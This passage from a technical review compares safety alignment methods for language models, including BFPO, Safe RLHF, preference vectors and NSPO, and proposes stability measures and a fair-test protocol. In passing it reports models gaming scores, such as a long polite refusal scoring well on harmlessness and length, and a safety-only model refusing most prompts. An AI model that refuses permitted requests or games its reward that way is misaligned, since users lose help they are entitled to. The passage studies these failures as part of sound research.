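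When applied to one response at a time, this rule reinforces only answers that are better than expected on every objective. In the untrained example, the advantages for A, B and C are +1, 0 and −1 for helpfulness, and −1.33, +0.67 and +0.67 for safety. No answer has a positive advantage on both objectives, so the rule reinforces nothing, although the minimum-norm direction improves both objectives from the same starting point. If applied to batch averages, the rule would put all its weight on the objective with the smaller average, which here is helpfulness, and training would make the toxic answer more likely.

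He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, assuming smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate. The proof uses the advantages that remain after PAMA removes the negative ones. The example suggests that a point where this reduced signal is zero need not be stationary for the original objectives.

The largest PAMA experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to give answers that were harmless and as long as possible. PAMA improved steadily on both scores, while an approximate version of MGDA oscillated strongly and fixed weighting settled at a lower level of harmlessness. This is some evidence that PAMA is stable, but length is a poor substitute for helpfulness, because a long, polite refusal would score well on both harmlessness and length.

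### BFPO: two preferences in one label

Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) combines the two aims before training begins. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use pairs of answers for which they know which is more helpful and whether each is safe. They turn this information into a single number, the label:

label = 3/2 · S_more − 1/2 · S_less − α

S_more is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it is harmful, S_less is the same for the less helpful answer, and α is a constant. The loss for each pair is

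(log[π(more)/π_ref(more)] − log[π(less)/π_ref(less)] − label/τ)²

where τ plays the role of β. A positive label makes the more helpful answer relatively more likely, and a negative label makes it less likely. As in DPO, training then needs no separate reward model.

The role of α is easier to see if we rearrange the label:

label = (S_more − S_less) + (S_more + S_less)/2 − α

The first bracket is the difference in safety, which always has a weight of 1. The rest is credit for being more helpful, and α sets its size.

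| More helpful answer / less helpful answer | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / harmful | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Safe / safe | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmful / harmful | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful / safe | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues want to rank safe, helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful answers that give little help, and detailed harmful answers last. In the table, only α = 0.5 gives all four labels the intended signs. They use that value in a small artificial test but report α = −0.5 for their language models. Under the printed formula, α = −0.5 would remove any preference for a safe refusal over a helpful but harmful answer. The code may use the opposite sign, so developers should check the four labels before training.

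In the wasps' nest example, with τ = 1 and each pair appearing equally often, α = 0.5 gives 15 percent A, 49 percent B and 35 percent C. With α = −0.5, the shares are 31, 51 and 19 percent. The share of B, the safe method, hardly changes, so changing α mainly shifts the balance between harmful answers and refusals. α is a fixed weight, like those that Dai and colleagues compared with Safe RLHF.

With τ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the model would almost always choose B whatever the sign of α. The constant then matters mainly for prompts where the only options are harmful help and a refusal.

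The paper proves that minimising this loss is equivalent to RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the policy being trained. In practice they come from stored datasets, so the equivalence is only approximate.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. The last column gives the share of harmless responses to prompts meant to draw out harmful content.

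| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both datasets | 13.3 | 95.2% |

BFPO was nearly as safe as training on safety data alone and far more helpful. But most of its lead over DPO on the same data may come from the squared loss, because IPO also uses one and already reached 89.8 percent. The labels made a bigger difference when the researchers trained a finished chat model further on 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. This training raised harmless responses from 62.9 to 88.8 percent with BFPO and to 72.8 percent with IPO.

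BFPO also outscored Beaver, the public Safe RLHF model, but Beaver started from an older base model, so the result is weak evidence that BFPO is the better method.

Setting α to zero lowered the share of harmless responses from 95 to 93 percent. By default, each update uses equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. When Zhang and colleagues also replaced this equal split with random sampling from the combined data, the share of harmless responses fell to 89 percent and the AlpacaEval score rose from 12.8 to 15.6. The proportion of safety data in each update is therefore a second fixed weight, and it had a larger effect than α in this experiment.

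## Testing which approach is more stable

Researchers have called both kinds of training unstable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because a developer has to fit separate reward and safety models and then update the policy and the multiplier together. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh write that searching for an equilibrium can take a lot of computation and be sensitive to the design of the game. Both claims are plausible, but they are inferred from how the methods work. Testing them requires a measurable definition of stability and runs of both kinds of method under the same conditions.

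### Five things to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Late swing in cost | Highest minus lowest average cost over the last fifth of training | The result depends on when training stops |
| Budget violation | Average cost of the final checkpoint minus the budget, or zero if that is negative | The model breaks its limit |
| Spread across seeds | Standard deviation of the final unsafe rate over several runs | A repeat run may give a different model |
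| Step-size sensitivity | Largest change in the final unsafe rate after halving or doubling a step size | The method needs careful tuning |
| Drift in overrefusal | Change in refusals of harmless requests over the last fifth of training | The model is still becoming more cautious |

A *random seed* is the number that fixes the order of the training data and the answers sampled during training, so any differences between runs that change only the seed are due to chance.

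A good final score doesn't show whether training was stable. In the wasps' nest example, two runs differed only in the multiplier's step size. After three updates, the average cost was +0.05 with the small step and −0.57 with the large one. Someone who looked only at the final checkpoint would prefer the large step, even though that run's cost kept jumping back to +0.33, a swing of 0.90. With the small step, the last update changed the cost by only 0.04.

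Part of any swing in average cost between checkpoints is measurement noise. If about half the answers get a cost of +1 and the rest get −1, and each checkpoint answers 1,000 prompts, the highest and lowest averages among ten checkpoints will typically differ by about 0.1 even when the policy isn't changing.

The cost should be measured on prompts that were not used in training. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, so a low cost on the training prompts is not enough. In its constrained RLHF experiment, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the Lagrangian objective on a separate batch in each round, which is good practice. However, that objective combines the reward with the cost weighted by the multiplier, so a rise in one can hide a change in the other. The experiment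 also caps the multiplier. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, every curve can flatten while the cost is still above its limit, so the cost needs to be checked against the limit separately.

Step-size sensitivity takes more runs to measure in a game, because each player has its own learning rate. Formenti and colleagues trained their leader at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and their follower at 2.5 times that, after a warm-up in which both rates started out equal. Halving both rates together would not show whether the ratio of 2.5 matters. Lagrangian training has a policy step and a multiplier step, and its starting multiplier can matter too. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) tested the effect of the starting multiplier on self-driving vehicles. With starting multipliers between 4 and 6, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier followed its route less accurately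 without driving much more safely. The results of the paper's own method hardly changed when its main setting went from 10 to 30. The paper attributes the PPO result to the growing multiplier, which directly scales up the policy's gradient. Safe RLHF divides its score by 1 + λ to prevent this scaling, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Preference games also have their own measure, the *duality gap*, which Cai and colleagues describe. Without a KL penalty, it is the best win rate any rival can achieve against a policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. At an equilibrium it is zero. In the cycle from the preference games, always giving the safe method has a gap of 0.2, because the toxic answer beats it 60 percent of the time. The equilibrium has a gap of zero, yet it gives the toxic answer a third of the time. The duality gap can therefore show whether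 a preference game has converged, but it can't be the common measure for a comparison about safety. It is also hard to measure for a language model, because someone has to train the strongest possible rival, and a weak rival makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare a game-based method with a Lagrangian method using the same starting model, data and scorers. The experiments with AdvGame, WaltzRL and Magnetic Preference Optimization don't include a Lagrangian method.

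*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) meets one of the requirements by comparing its Nash method, DENPO, with RLHF and other Nash methods using the same amount of compute. It reports that DENPO did better throughout. However, DENPO is designed to reach a small duality gap, not to limit harm.

The closest evidence comes from two papers that compare Safe RLHF with methods that aren't game-based. They can't show whether game-based methods are more stable, but they show how much an evaluation of Safe RLHF depends on how the method is run.

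### Preference vectors against Safe RLHF

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoid combining the two objectives during training. They use DPO to train four copies of a model: one on helpfulness labels, one on the same labels reversed, and two more on harmlessness labels in the same way. Subtracting the weights of the "unhelpful" model from those of the "helpful" one gives a helpfulness vector φ_help, and the other pair gives φ_harm. The final model is

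θ = θ_base + η_help · φ_help + η_harm · φ_harm

The main experiments set both coefficients η to 1. They are fixed weights, but a developer can change them in seconds without retraining.

Liang and colleagues compared this method with Safe RLHF on three base models, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has about 74,000 training examples, for both methods. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10. Higher is better in every column except the last, which gives the toxicity score from Google's Perspective API.

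| Base model and method | Helpful (reward model) | Harmless (cost model) | Helpful (GPT-4o) | Harmless (GPT-4o) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.047 |
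| Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, preference vectors | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 | 0.047 |

Both judges rated preference vectors more helpful than Safe RLHF on all three models. On harmlessness, Safe RLHF scored better with both the cost model and GPT-4o for Llama-3.1-8B, but the two judges gave opposite results for the other two models. In a small blind test with human raters, preference vectors had a much higher win rate than Safe RLHF for helpfulness (78 percent against 32) and a slightly lower one for harmlessness (52 percent against 55).

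Liang and colleagues also measured refusals on 817 ordinary factual questions. GPT-4o gave each answer a score from 0, for no refusal, to 1, for a complete refusal. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with training times on eight H100 GPUs:

| Method | Algorithm | Training time | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | PPO | 31 hours | 0.189 |
| Safe RLHF | PPO | 19 hours | 0.212 |
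| Preference vectors | DPO | 4 hours | 0.101 |
| DPO with safety first | DPO | 1 hour | 0.067 |
| BFPO | DPO | 1 hour | 0.065 |
| Preference vectors, PPO version | PPO | – | 0.698 |

Safe RLHF refused about twice as much as preference vectors, but most of the difference probably comes from PPO, or from the scorers it optimises, and not from the Lagrangian constraint. Reward Soup, which trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety and averages their weights, has no Lagrange multiplier and refused nearly as much as Safe RLHF. When Liang and colleagues rebuilt their own method with PPO in place of DPO, its refusal score rose from 0.101 to 0.698.

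The main scores come from single runs. Liang and colleagues compared only the preference vectors across three seeds, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With DPO, the similarity was 0.999 for both vectors. With PPO, it was 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, although the four trained models behind those vectors each had a similarity between 0.87 and 0.93. Subtracting one model's weights from another's to get each vector probably removes changes that all PPO runs share and leaves mostly noise. These results suggest that PPO is less repeatable than DPO, but they compare weights, and two models with different weights can still have the same unsafe rate.

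### Null-space training against Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF did far worse in a paper from December 2025. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to train for safety without damaging a model's other abilities. Their method, NSPO, collects the inputs K that reach each layer of the model while it works on 1,000 general tasks. If the layer has weights W, its output is WK. NSPO allows only updates Δ for which ΔK is close to zero, since

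(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK ≈ WK

Safety training can then change how the layer handles other inputs while barely changing how it handles these. The training uses GRPO without a KL penalty and takes its reward from the safety classifier Llama-Guard-4-12B.

Niu and colleagues started from two chat models that already had safety training. The table gives, as percentages, the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench, the win rate against Alpaca-7B on AlpacaEval, and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

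| Training | Llama3-8B: unsafe | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 96.2 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 81.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 52.6 | 51.7 | 32.3 | 57.0 | 75.3 |
| One-shot multiplier | 6.8 | 95.7 | 75.0 | 17.8 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 97.2 | 78.3 | 11.3 | 95.2 | 83.9 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 93.2 | 76.4 | 0.5 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

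Safe RLHF made the Llama model less safe on all seven safety benchmarks and the Qwen model less safe on five of them. It also seriously damaged general ability. The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues also enforces its constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, but it changed both models little, so the multiplier shouldn't be blamed for Safe RLHF's results.

The settings are a more likely cause. Niu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with its official scripts and hyperparameters, which Dai and colleagues developed for Alpaca-7B. The training loss includes supervised learning on the Alpaca dataset. This does little harm to a model that already writes like Alpaca, but it could pull a much better chat model down towards Alpaca's level. The AlpacaEval scores are consistent with this, since the Llama model beat Alpaca-7B only 53 percent of the time after Safe RLHF. The same supervised learning could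 also have weakened the model's existing safety training. Alternatively, as in the GAPO comparison, the chat models may already have met the cost budget, so the multiplier fell towards zero. A plot of the multiplier during training would help to separate these explanations, but the main results include only final scores.

The paper gives each score a standard deviation "across three independent runs", but on GSM8K and AlpacaEval these figures seem to reflect the number of test questions, not how much a second training run would differ. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a model that answers 51.7 percent correctly has a sampling error of √(0.517 × 0.483 / 1,319), or 1.38 percentage points. The paper gives exactly 1.38 for Safe RLHF. The AlpacaEval figures match their sampling errors almost as closely.

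A third paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), reports a much better result for Safe RLHF, with win rates of 79.4 percent for helpfulness and 76.5 percent for harmlessness, and an average cost of −2.97. The paper's own method was only slightly ahead, at 80.7 and 82.1 percent and a cost of −3.03. Because Safe RLHF's results vary this much between papers, it can't serve as a common reference point. A game that beat it by 20 points in one paper might still be worse than a method that beat it by 10 points in another.

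### Other explanations for a gap

Even with well-chosen settings, a comparison can measure something other than the two training methods.

NSPO was trained with a recent 12-billion-parameter safety classifier and Safe RLHF with its own cost model, so part of the gap between them may come from the scorers. Liang and colleagues also tested policies using reward and cost models trained on the same dataset as those policies. A policy that learns quirks in that dataset's labels can score well without being safer, which may be one reason GPT-4o's ratings differed from the cost model's.

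NSPO trained on about 11,000 prompts, while its competitors trained on the full set of about 27,000. Such differences are harder to control in adversarial games because the attacker keeps writing new prompts. A constrained method that wasn't trained on those prompts could perform worse for that reason, even if its training was more stable.

WaltzRL needs an extra model at run time, its feedback agent, for every answer. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged and treats text generation as a game between two players. At each step, one player chooses the next piece of text and the other puts more weight on whichever objective is doing worst. This method also has to run a value function for each objective alongside the model, to estimate how the answer will turn out.

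That game also shows why competing methods need scores on the same scale. In the wasps' nest example, with safety as negative cost and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the safe method, which scores 1 on both objectives. Doubling all the safety scores would make helpfulness the weaker objective, and the best policy would then give the toxic answer 20 percent of the time.

Average scores can hide refusals. A policy that gives the toxic answer half the time and refuses the other half has an average helpfulness of 1, the same as a policy that always gives the safe method. In Li and colleagues' GAPO experiments, the model trained only for safety got the highest harmlessness score by refusing most prompts.

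### A fair test

These steps would compare the two approaches directly:

1. **Use the same starting models.** Include one with little safety training and one that is already fairly safe, since Safe RLHF gave such different results on the two kinds.
2. **Share the labels and scorers.** Train the reward and cost models on one set of human labels, and check the cost model's zero point on a few hundred new answers. If one of the methods is a preference game, train its preference model on the same labels. Preferences calculated from a combined reward and cost score would rule out cycles.
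3. **Share the prompts.** Save every prompt that the attacker writes and train the constrained method on those as well. Also train a defender on the saved prompts with fixed weighting. If it does as well as the full game, the benefit came from the prompts.
4. **Give each method the same tuning budget.** Allow the same number of trial runs and the same GPU time, and choose settings on separate validation prompts. The cost budget, the multiplier's step and any supervised term all count as settings.
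5. **Repeat the best configuration with several seeds.** Then halve and double each step size in turn, including the ratio between the two players' learning rates.
6. **Record the whole of training.** At regular intervals, test the model on the same held-out prompts and plot its cost, unsafe rate, overrefusal and general ability, along with the multiplier or the attacker's success rate. Decide in advance which checkpoint counts as the final one, because picking the best afterwards would hide the swings.
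7. **Use an independent judge.** It should have played no part in training, and people should check a sample of its decisions on both harmful answers and refusals.
8. **Compare overrefusal at equal unsafe rates.** Train each method at several levels of strictness, using the budget for a constrained method and the payoffs or the mix of prompts for a game.

Comparing methods at the same level of safety matters because any method can reduce refusals by allowing more harm. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, BFPO refused least on Llama-3.1-8B, but GPT-4o rated its harmlessness at only 5.94, compared with 8.44 for Safe RLHF. Suppose one method gives 3 percent unsafe answers with 14 percent overrefusal at a strict setting, and 7 percent with 6 percent at a looser one. At 5 percent unsafe answers, its overrefusal would be about 10 percent by interpolation. A rival with 5 percent unsafe answers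 and 8 percent overrefusal is the better choice at that level of safety, although the first method's looser setting has the lowest overrefusal.

If one of the methods being compared uses extra models at run time, the others should get similar resources, such as a safety filter or a second attempt at each answer.

### How many prompts and runs

Small differences in unsafe rates need large tests. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of harmful prompts and another to 8 percent. A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's *power*), with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of prompts for each model is then

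n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. Measuring overrefusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, and the same formula gives how many are needed.

Many popular benchmarks are much smaller. Niu and colleagues used 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, and a test of that size would detect the difference between unsafe rates of 5 and 8 percent only about 14 percent of the time. On that test, NSPO reduced the Llama model's unsafe rate from 2.0 to 1.3 percent, a difference of less than one answer in 100.

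Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the models often fail on the same ones. If the first model alone fails on 4.5 percent of prompts and the second alone fails on 1.5 percent, about 520 prompts are enough for a paired test.

These numbers reflect only variation from the choice of prompts, so they can show that two particular models differ but not that one *method* is better. Han's three runs with an adaptive multiplier ended with between 5.1 and 9.8 percent harmful answers, which suggests a standard deviation between seeds of about 2 percentage points. With one run per method, the difference between methods would then have a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, from seeds alone. Testing on more prompts won't reduce this error, which is almost as large as the 3-point difference in question.

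Each method would need about nine runs, with about 1,100 prompts for each run, to keep the 80 percent power. Liang and colleagues report 19 hours per run for Safe RLHF, so nine runs would occupy eight H100 GPUs for a week, not counting any tuning or changes to the step sizes. Three runs per method would take a third of the GPU time and could still reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, enough to expose a failure as large as the one Niu and colleagues found.
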